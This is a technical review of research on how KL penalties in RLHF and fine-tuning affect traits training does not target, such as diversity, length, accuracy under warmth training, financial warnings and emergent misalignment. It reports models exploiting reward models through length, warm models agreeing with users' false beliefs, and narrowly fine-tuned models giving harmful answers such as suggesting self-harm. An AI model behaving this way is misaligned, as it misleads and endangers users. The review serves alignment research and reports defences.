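Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, using Stiennon and colleagues' preference data. They compared the reference model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, with a model trained from it by PPO at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

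The reward model scores one summary at a time, so it can't reward or penalise variety. But even the exact optimum loses some variety because it makes low-scoring responses rarer, so a drop in variety after RLHF is compatible with the anchoring argument. Kirk and colleagues found a large drop in variety of wording and meaning, and no clear change in contradictions.

Changing the coefficient gives a better test. As β grows, the exact optimum approaches the reference model, so variety should return to the reference model's level. If scores typically vary by about one point, the optimum at β = 1 is only about half a nat from the reference model over a whole summary. In models trained at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, however, larger coefficients gave less varied summaries, and generally worse ones.

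The exact optimum can't easily explain that result, so training probably ended elsewhere. The paper doesn't identify a cause. One possible cause is that the training code rescaled its learning signal to a standard size in each batch. When a large penalty cancels most of the reward, much of what remains is noise, and rescaling would amplify it. Nobody has tested this explanation here, and the sweep covers one model on one task.

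A comparison with best-of-16 sampling gives some evidence about shared parameters. The researchers took one summary of each post and measured variety across the 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries were slightly more alike than the reference model's, while the best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the reference model's in wording and meaning. Both methods used the same reward model, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the difference. Training may have taught the RLHF model a style on some posts that it then used on others. But the RLHF model may also have moved further from the reference model than best-of-16 can.

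### Length

Reward models do score length, at least indirectly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

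To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, one study sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT came from higher rewards at similar lengths, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer responses.

They then raised β from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept training from converging.

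| Dataset | Tokens, reference | Tokens, β = 0.04 | Tokens, β = 0.12 | Reward gain, β = 0.04 | Reward gain, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

On WebGPT, the larger coefficient (β = 0.12) prevented most of the growth in length. On Stack and RLCD, it reduced the reward gain and hardly changed length. Stack responses were already close to the length limit, which may explain part of that result. Language models acting as judges preferred the β = 0.12 responses to the β = 0.04 ones only 43% to 45% of the time.

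Longer responses scored higher, so the exact optimum would also make responses longer. These results therefore don't test whether a KL penalty preserves unscored attributes. They show that the penalty is an imprecise way to limit an unwanted side effect of the reward, and it may even favour the simplest rewarded features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on length.

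Changing the reward worked better in one case. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers did not win more often, the trained model's responses averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the reference model's. The judges preferred them to the standard model's responses 57% of the time. The same change worked less well on RLCD, and on WebGPT training failed to raise the reward.

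### When length is the only thing rewarded

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the anchoring argument. They replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens and is highest at a chosen target, so it certainly doesn't score any other attribute, including quality. At the exact optimum, responses of a given length would be just as good as the reference model's responses of that length.

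For comparison, they also sampled eight responses from the reference model and kept the longest, which changes length without changing the model's weights. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred each method's responses to ordinary responses from the reference model, with average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
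| Length reward, β = 0.04 | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

On WebGPT and RLCD, the model trained with a penalty did better than longest-of-eight even though its responses were shorter, so its advantage probably came from something other than length. Quality seems to have changed despite the penalty, even though the reward didn't depend on quality.

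The change was an improvement here, and it was larger with the penalty than without it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the reference model rarely writes, so the model lengthened its responses with more description. That fits the entanglement argument, since the weight changes that made responses longer also seem to have made them more informative. The evidence is indirect, because the judges may favour certain lengths and the experiment didn't compare responses of exactly equal length.

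### Quality at a given KL divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked whether a KL penalty makes outputs better by human standards. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

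As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that other researchers found a similar curve for DPO. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same. A larger penalty only made the model stop changing sooner, much like ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

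The penalty did raise the score from the smaller reward model at a given KL divergence. For any model $\pi$, let $\pi^*$ be the exact optimum with the same average reward. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the least KL needed to reach this reward, and the second measures changes that earned no reward. At the same total KL, the penalty gave a higher reward, which makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The penalty therefore reduced unrewarded change, as the anchoring argument predicts, but the extra reward did not raise the gold score.

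In the runs without a penalty, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve comparable optimisation. By the same equation, the excess must come from unrewarded changes. The experiments don't identify which attributes changed, but they suggest that training without a penalty can alter a great deal that the reward ignores.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, removed the KL penalty from RLHF that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which here had about 0.2% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Other language models compared the results with an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 37% of the time, the model trained with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.02 won 46.7%, and the model trained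 with no penalty won 48.2%.

They suspect that LoRA already keeps the model close to its starting point, but they lacked the resources to train all the weights and check. A win rate is also weak evidence about unscored attributes. Their result on factual accuracy is more relevant. PPO made responses less factual, and training with LoRA largely avoided this. Singhal and colleagues also used LoRA, so the KL penalty may have had less effect in their runs than it would in full training.

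### Rewards that a program can check

More recent experiments often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a problem, such as a maths question, and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not. All correct answers to a problem earn the same reward, and there is no reward model that could score some of them higher by mistake. The exact optimum therefore leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and researchers can test this prediction directly.

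In practice, variety among correct answers often falls. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to solve database problems in five styles. After training with GRPO and the usual KL penalty, most of its answers to each question used a single style. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, greatly reduced this loss of variety. The exact optimum would also favour a style that was more often correct, but only to a limited extent. If the five styles were equally common in the reference model and one was always correct, a style that was correct half the time would keep at least half as much probability as the best one, however small β became.

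*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how training changes the mix of correct answers, in a controlled environment with five random seeds. It compares several penalties over a range of coefficients. At a similar final accuracy of about 96%, the paper's own penalty kept this mix closest to the reference model's. The others either changed the mix more or reached lower accuracy.

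There is also evidence that the ordinary penalty helps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) combines theory with experiments on planning tasks. Diversity declined continuously without a KL penalty, and adding one preserved some of it but lowered accuracy in training. According to the paper, the penalty should help when the starting model is already capable and slow learning when it is weak.

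Some of what researchers call collapse may already be present in the reference model. If that model solves a problem one way 99 times for every time it uses another, the exact optimum keeps that ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) reports that adding a KL penalty, in either direction, is not enough to produce broad coverage of high-reward answers. The anchoring argument concerns the more modest goal of preserving the variety in the reference model.

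### When the code doesn't apply the intended penalty

The penalty applied in training may also differ from the one in the written objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) analyses common ways of adding it. The true gradient of the KL divergence has two parts, one from the change in the KL estimate on the sampled text and one from the change in which texts the model samples. Many implementations include only one.

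Leaving out the second part can remove almost all of the penalty's effect. If the code adds the simplest estimate of KL, the difference in log-probabilities on the sampled text, directly to the loss, its gradient averages zero because a model's probabilities sum to one. Even at β = 1, the penalty would then add only noise. When Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on maths problems, training became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1.

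Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, and led to better results on maths and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss. This trained stably but doesn't optimise the intended objective, so the theorems about the exact optimum don't strictly apply to it, and the same β can mean different things in two papers.

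### Current practice

A fixed reference model is still standard when the reward comes from a reward model. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, that this reference is usually the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage. Developers training models to reason often dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning.

The use of KL penalties is changing most for models that use tools over many steps. Lambert says in his 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the developers of the open model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models train without a reference model. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so it set β = 0 in the final recipe for TMax, its terminal-using agent. The team's open-instruct code still offers a fixed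 coefficient of 0.05.

These recipes limit a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained on them. In large training systems the two can differ, especially over long tool-using sessions. DPPO estimates how much their predictions differ at each token and ignores tokens where the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use similar filters. This keeps individual updates reliable, but the generating copy is also updated during training, so the filters can't hold an attribute at its original rate.

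### A reference model that moves

Developers can also keep a KL penalty but replace the reference model during training. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning process. Suppose a company trains the warmth chatbot in four rounds at β = 2, using the latest model as the reference for each round.

If every round reaches its exact optimum, four rounds multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/2}$ four times, which has the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. In general, $k$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a coefficient $k$ times smaller. In the worked example, four rounds therefore bring dependence to 8.65% of replies, and further rounds would move it closer to the 10% ceiling.

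Shared parameters make the difference larger. In the version of the example with one parameter θ, a single round at β = 2 raises the share of replies that encourage dependence from 5.2% to 7.6%. After four rounds with a moving reference, about 80% of replies are warm, 21% of those encourage dependence, and the overall rate is 18%. Each round moves the model at most 0.03 nats from that round's reference, but the final model is 0.37 nats from the original, so a developer who monitors only the KL within each round would see almost none of this drift.

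By the fourth round, the penalty also helps preserve the side effect. In its reference model, 18% of warm replies encourage dependence, so returning to the original 10% would increase the KL divergence.

PPO can still slow drift by discouraging large changes from a recent version of the model. Gao and colleagues found that this made the KL from the original model grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain. But without a fixed reference, the objective doesn't pull attributes back to their original rates, so the anchoring argument doesn't apply. Lambert points to evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. That may keep many unscored attributes roughly unchanged, though the evidence concerns abilities, not habits such as encouraging dependence.

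## Two studies of training for style: warm answers and short answers

In two studies of habits rather than abilities, researchers trained language models to write in a particular style and then measured behaviour that the style was not meant to affect. They mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. The results can therefore show that changing one attribute also changes others, but not how well a KL penalty would prevent this.

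### Warmer replies, more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The training data came from 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the meaning and every fact unchanged. The researchers checked this by comparing 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

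After two passes through the data, all five models wrote much warmer text. The researchers measured warmth by how much more probable a text is, according to the older model GPT-2, after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

They then asked the original and warm models general-knowledge questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, medical questions, and questions about conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the worst combinations of model and question better than the typical one. In the study's 2025 preprint, *Training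 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o mostly lost between 2 and 8 points of accuracy, and the smallest Llama model lost a quarter of a point on plain questions.

Warm models made more errors than the originals, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote. It was 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In the preprint's regression, the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and 11.0 points when the user stated a false one, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". Extra sycophancy therefore accounts for only about 3.4 points of the 11-point gap.

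The change mostly did not show up on standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed about the same, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. So training probably left the larger models with the knowledge they needed but changed how they used it in conversation. A developer who checked only benchmarks like these would have concluded that warmth training was harmless.

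### Ruling out other explanations

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The error rates also leave out refusals, except on the conspiracy questions, where a refusal counts as correct. That matters if training changes which questions a model declines. According to the preprint, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts before training and only 50 afterwards, while the smallest Llama model's refusals fell from 708 to 56. Even if the two warm models got all the extra questions wrong, this would raise their medical error rates by at most about 5 points. The other three models declined few medical questions in either version, so refusals can't explain the overall result.

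A more serious possibility is that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have caused the damage. The rewriting kept the facts in ChatGPT's replies, which may differ from those the trained model would have given. To test this, the researchers trained three of the models on a "cold" version of the same replies that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. In 79% of the conditions, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models.

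In the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors introduced by the warm rewriting would probably have carried over to the cold replies, yet the cold models did not get worse, so corrupted training data is an unlikely cause.

The table gives the preprint's results for two of the models. Each number is the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

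| Model and question | Warm fine-tuning | Cold fine-tuning | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion: plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion: false belief | −13.2 | +0.1 | −9.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion: false belief and sadness | −27.5 | −0.2 | −10.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion: plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion: false belief | −4.5 | +5.9 | +0.5 |
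| Llama, 70 billion: false belief and sadness | −10.2 | +4.2 | −3.7 |

The cold control doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because its rewriting prompt also asks for efficient, clear delivery of information, which could itself improve accuracy. For the Llama model, the 12-point difference between warm and cold training on plain questions combines a loss from warm training with a gain from cold training. A model trained on the original, unrewritten replies would show how much of the loss came from the conversations themselves.

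*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the warmth explanation. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the decline after fine-tuning on this collection of ChatGPT conversations to distribution shift, meaning that the conversations are unlike the text the models would otherwise learn from or write. The size and direction of warmth's effects varied with the task, the model and the training method, so the 7.43-point average is a poor estimate of the harm warmth does in general. The results still allow for a smaller effect of warmth itself, which the difference between warm and cold training also suggests.

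### Warmth from a prompt alone

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to make three of the original models warmer without training, by putting similar style instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. This had weaker and less consistent effects than fine-tuning. The Qwen model became less accurate in all 18 reported combinations of emotional context and user belief, by between 1.6 and 11.8 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model became more accurate in 15 of the 18 and less accurate in the other three, where the user stated a false belief and was also sad, angry or facing high stakes.

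Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so Qwen's loss of accuracy must come from a link between warmth and error that already existed in the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two origins. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model trained on human writing could learn that pattern. Human raters may also have preferred warm replies to correct ones during earlier preference training. In either case, the reference model would already have the link before warmth training.

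This is similar to correlation in the reference model, but not quite the same. The exact optimum depends on how accurate the reference model's warm replies to ordinary prompts are. An instruction to act like a close friend might bring out behaviour that otherwise rarely accompanies warmth. To measure the correlation directly, researchers could sample many ordinary replies to each question, score their warmth, and compare the error rates of the warmer and cooler ones.

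An existing link between warmth and lower accuracy doesn't explain the Llama model's results as easily, because fine-tuning reduced its accuracy in every condition while the prompt usually raised it. Shared parameters could explain the difference if the weight changes that made replies warmer also made them less accurate. The distribution shift from the ChatGPT conversations could also explain it. The prompt may have added less warmth than fine-tuning did, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

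Other prompting experiments suggest that the link is common but varies a lot between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used prompts to give 13 open models agreeable or disagreeable personalities. Agreeable personalities made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, considerably more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

*FIGS* (2026) tested the link in the opposite direction in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to respond poorly to users' feelings. In a smaller test on four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two. Accuracy and emotional support therefore remain linked in current models, at least when developers steer them with short instructions.

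### What the warmth study says about a KL penalty

The study supports the entanglement argument. The researchers tried to change only the style of the training replies, and the models' accuracy fell.

The training had no KL penalty, so the study doesn't test the anchoring argument, but its results allow a rough estimate of how large a penalty would have been. If warmth training raises the error rate from 20% to 27.4%, the change in correctness alone requires at least 0.016 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.0016 reward points at β = 0.1. Even for the largest loss in the table, where Qwen's error rate rose from 23% to 51%, the minimum is only 0.18 nats, or 0.018 points. If models easily lost accuracy as they became warmer, a penalty of this size would do little to prevent it during a training run of ordinary length.

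Training with a reward for warmth could also have different effects from training on warm examples, since reinforcement learning lets a model find its own way to be warm. According to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reinforcement learning for empathy improved empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty about users' beliefs. This kind of training is closer to the worked example than supervised fine-tuning is. To test the anchoring argument, researchers would need to repeat it at several KL coefficients and compare accuracy at the same level of warmth.

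The warmth study measured how models answer questions with clear right answers, but not whether users become more attached to warmer models. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely share their feelings while asking a factual question.

### Shorter answers in Korean

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used the kind of control that the warmth study lacked. Han trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer Korean prompts in short, plain prose. Before training, 97% of the model's replies had bullet points and the median reply was at least 1,329 characters long. After training on 519 examples, almost no replies had bullet points and the median length was 152 characters.

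Han measured two behaviours that the training didn't target. One was how often the model answered questions it should have declined to answer. KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark for social bias, includes questions about people from different social groups where the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between them, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. The original model chose someone anyway on 18.6% of 8,139 such questions.

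To separate the effect of style from that of fine-tuning, Han trained other versions on the same 519 prompts with the same settings, changing only the training replies. A neutral version learned from Qwen3.8-27B's original replies, before a program rewrote them into the target style. Another learned from those original replies cut off at the length of the short ones. Han also wrote a set of short replies that kept the originals' hedges and clarifying questions. Han trained each version three times with different random seeds.

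| Replies used in training | Change in answer rate, three runs (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plain style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Neutral (not rewritten) | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Neutral, cut to the short length | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The model answered more often after style training and less often after neutral training, a difference of 2.34 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). Comparing the style-trained model only with the original would have given a misleading estimate of the effect of style, because fine-tuning on these prompts itself lowered the answer rate. The same could be true of the warmth study.

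The neutral result is surprising because that version was trained on replies by the same model, and training on random samples of a model's own output gives no systematic push. But Han had filtered the replies, for example to remove those that mixed in other languages, and the prompts covered only certain topics. This selection may have been enough to change how often the model answered.

The effects are small and come from few runs. Only one of the three style runs differed from the original model by more than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With three runs on each side, the most common exact test can't produce a p-value below 0.10, however clearly the groups separate. Compressing one trained model's weights into a lower-precision format, with no further training, raised its answer rate by 3.1 points, more than any style run did.

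Han couldn't determine which feature of the short replies was responsible. Shortening the neutral replies also removed many of their hedges and clarifying questions, and the models trained on the shortened replies still wrote long ones, with a median of about 1,300 characters. Results for the version that kept its hedges varied so much between runs that their average means little.

### Answer rate and composition

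Answering more often matters because most of the answers were stereotypes. Let $A$ be the share of ambiguous questions the model answers, and $L$ the share of those answers that match a stereotype. The share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer is $S = A \times L$. For any two models, labelled 0 and 1,

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L.$$

The first term is the change caused by answering more or less often, with the mix of answers held fixed, and the second is the change caused by a different mix. In the first style run, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more questions and 0.09 from a change in the mix. Han made 17 such comparisons between trained models and the original, including models with further safety or compliance training. The first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, and the second from 0 to 0.45.

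The equation is always true, so only the sizes of its two terms are evidence. The split resembles the conditional-rate test, with answering in place of warmth and stereotypes in place of encouraging dependence. In the worked example at β = 0.5, the first term accounts for the whole rise in warm replies that encourage dependence at the exact optimum, but only about a third of it when one parameter controls both traits. Han's results look like the exact-optimum case.

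That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trained model and the original don't answer the same questions. Han shows the problem with a model that had a further round of safety training. Its stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, while its answers that went against the stereotype fell proportionally more, from 223 to 40. The stereotyped share of its answers therefore rose from 86% to 93%. That rise can look like increased bias, even though 517 of the 535 remaining stereotyped answers were already stereotyped before the safety training.

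Pooling different prompts causes the same difficulty in the warmth example. Han therefore doesn't conclude that the model's underlying preference for stereotypes stayed the same. Also, the model always gave its single most likely answer, so each question was either answered or not. The conditional-rate test would need many sampled answers to each question.

The safety training is also the only stage in either study with something like a KL penalty. Han used DPO, which is derived from the KL-regularised objective, with β = 0.15. On 637 prompts unrelated to safety, Chinese fragments in the model's Korean replies rose from 5 to 31 characters per 10,000. Nobody intended to reward this. The preferred replies in the training pairs may have contained more Chinese than the rejected ones, in which case DPO rewarded it directly. If they didn't, shared parameters are a plausible cause, and the penalty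 in DPO didn't prevent the change. Counting the Chinese characters in the training pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Missing financial warnings

The other untargeted behaviour was giving investors the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as that they may lose their principal or that deposit insurance doesn't cover a product. Han gave each model 48 prompts about securities, three times each, and used two automatic detectors to look for the required warnings. Where warnings were required, the stricter detector found them in 27.6% of cases for the original model and 6.1% for the style-trained one. The looser detector found them in 36.4% and 14.0%. Warnings fell by about 22 percentage points by both measures.

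Short replies leave less room for warnings, so length was an obvious explanation. Han first adjusted for length statistically, which made the style-trained model look better than the original. But training had changed the lengths, so the adjustment also removed part of the effect under study. Han discarded that analysis and instead instructed both models to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, on a larger set of prompts.

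Most of the gap disappeared when both models were assigned the same length. At 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained model gave 3 to 5 points fewer warnings than the original. At 100 and 200 characters, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The original model therefore also leaves out warnings when asked to be brief, and style training mainly made brevity the default.

In the worked example's terms, reply length is the trained trait and the missing warning is the attribute tied to it. Most of the fall in warnings fits a tie already present in the original model. The remaining 3 to 5 points at longer lengths could come from shared parameters. The equal results at 100 characters are weaker evidence, because if a model rarely gives warnings in very short replies, its warning rate can't fall much further.

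Han cautions that the experiment shows length is enough to produce most of the fall, but doesn't prove that training caused the fall by shortening replies. An instruction to write 200 characters could affect a reply differently than a learned habit of brevity does.

Developers can keep replies short without losing warnings by training on the warnings directly. Han trained the style-trained model further on examples that included warnings. The stricter detector then found warnings in 94.5% of the cases that required them, and at every assigned length the model's warning rate was 60 to 82 percentage points higher than the original model's. Its replies were still much shorter than the original's. Weakening the new style instead would have brought back some warnings, but also the long replies.

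The warning results are less certain than the KoBBQ results because nobody has checked either warning detector against human judgement, and how often the two agreed depended on the model. When the looser detector found a warning, the stricter one also found one 99% of the time for the model trained on warnings, but only 44% of the time for the style-trained model.

Han also can't verify which model produced which set of replies. In the KoBBQ runs, the test program confirmed the model's name with the server before recording anything. In the warning runs, the program recorded only the name it had requested, and it reused the same network connection settings for different models. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the check had covered the warning runs too, and Han corrected this. The median reply length differed about thirteenfold between the sets, so a single model with the same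 instructions probably didn't produce them all. But this doesn't show that each set came from the intended model, and the connections no longer exist to check.

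## KL penalties against harmful traits that spread from narrow fine-tuning

Other researchers have directly tested KL penalties against emergent misalignment, a more alarming side effect than factual errors or missing warnings. It occurs when a model that learns from harmful answers in one field starts giving harmful answers in others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to code, for example, suggesting self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question.

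The training data consisted only of coding prompts, so the harmful traits must have spread to other prompts through shared parameters. This spread is a strong test of whether a KL penalty can contain the side effects of narrow fine-tuning.

### A penalty on the fine-tuning data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields, using the loss

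$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is low when the model gives high probability to the training answers. The second measures how far the trained model's predictions are from the original model's on the same text. Here β weighs the KL against the log-probability of the data, rather than against reward as in RLHF, so β values from the two settings aren't comparable.

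The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and held-out questions from the field it had trained on. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Field | General, no penalty | General, β = 0.1 | In-field, no penalty | In-field, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
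| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |

The original model gave harmful answers to the general questions 0.08% of the time. The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the spread of harmful behavior to these questions, even though it wasn't computed on them. It also reduced learning in the fine-tuning field, but by less.

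If a single parameter controlled both in-field and general behaviour, as in the worked example, a penalty would shrink both shifts in log-odds by the same proportion. This is roughly what happened in security, where the penalised model kept 53% of the shift on general questions and 55% of the shift in-field. In medicine it kept 52% on general questions but 89% in-field, and in code 39% and 68%. Training could therefore partly separate the harmful specialism from the general trait in medicine and code, but not in security.

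The best coefficient also varied by field. At β = 0.03, the code model gave harmful general answers only 0.5% of the time and still learned the insecure code almost fully (50.2%). The same coefficient left general harm at 10.3% in medicine and 18.4% in legal advice. At β = 0.3, general harm was below 0.1% in every field, but in-field harm fell to between 0.6% and 7.5%. A developer who didn't know the right value in advance would probably either fail to prevent much of the spread or stop the model from learning.

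Emergent misalignment was stronger in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 40.8% of general answers were harmful after legal training without a penalty. With β = 0.1, that share fell to 5.8%, and in-field harm fell from 31.3% to 7.7%.

Almost all of these figures come from single runs. The paper reports two rates of harmful general answers for the 7-billion-parameter legal model at β = 0.1, 2.2% and 3.0%. That difference is small compared with the fall from 25%, but it could matter when comparing defences that all reach 1% to 5%.

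### Tasks the penalty made harder

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty interferes with harmless training. They invented arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning (for example, "+" means multiplication). Without a penalty, the model learned to solve 30% to 38% of these problems. With the penalty at β = 0.1, it did no better than the untrained model, which solved 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on ordinary arithmetic.

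They expected similar trouble with Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before training, the model answered none of the Faroese reading questions correctly by exact match. After training, it got 44.6% right with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers are phrases from a passage, which the model can probably already find in other languages, so it may need to change few of its predictions. The swapped operators, by contrast, require it to reverse predictions it was almost certain about.

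The formula alone doesn't explain the complete failure on swapped operators. Suppose the training data always contain a token that the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, a model that could set each probability separately would minimise the loss by producing that token about 68% of the time. For a token with a 1% chance, the figure is 99.6%. Either training ended far from the minimum, or the code weighted the KL more heavily than in the formula, for instance by summing the divergence over tokens while averaging the other term. In either case, a developer can't predict from the coefficient alone how much the model will be able to learn.

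### Protecting ordinary prompts directly

A developer can train on ordinary prompts alongside the harmful training text instead of penalising changes on that text. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless requests from a public dataset, had the original model answer them, and mixed these answers into the fine-tuning data.

This is also a form of KL penalty. When the answers come from the reference model, the average training loss on a prompt is

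$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term, the entropy of the reference model's answers, doesn't depend on the trained model, so lowering this loss lowers the KL divergence on ordinary prompts. This divergence is measured in the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

With 5% extra data of this kind, harmful general answers fell to 2.5% after legal training, 4.5% after medical training and 1.6% after security training. In-field harm remained as common as with no defence (23.4%, 54.0% and 17.3%). So this model can learn to give harmful answers in one field without picking up the general trait. Training on the harmful data alone didn't produce this result, but adding a small amount of training on ordinary prompts did.

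Where a KL penalty is applied therefore seems to matter as much as its size. A penalty on the fine-tuning text works against learning the task itself, whereas a penalty on general prompts works against the spread of harmful traits where it occurs. The ordinary penalty did do better on coherence, with only 2.3% of the legal model's general answers incoherent, compared with 14.5% for the model with mixed-in answers and 22.7% for the undefended one.

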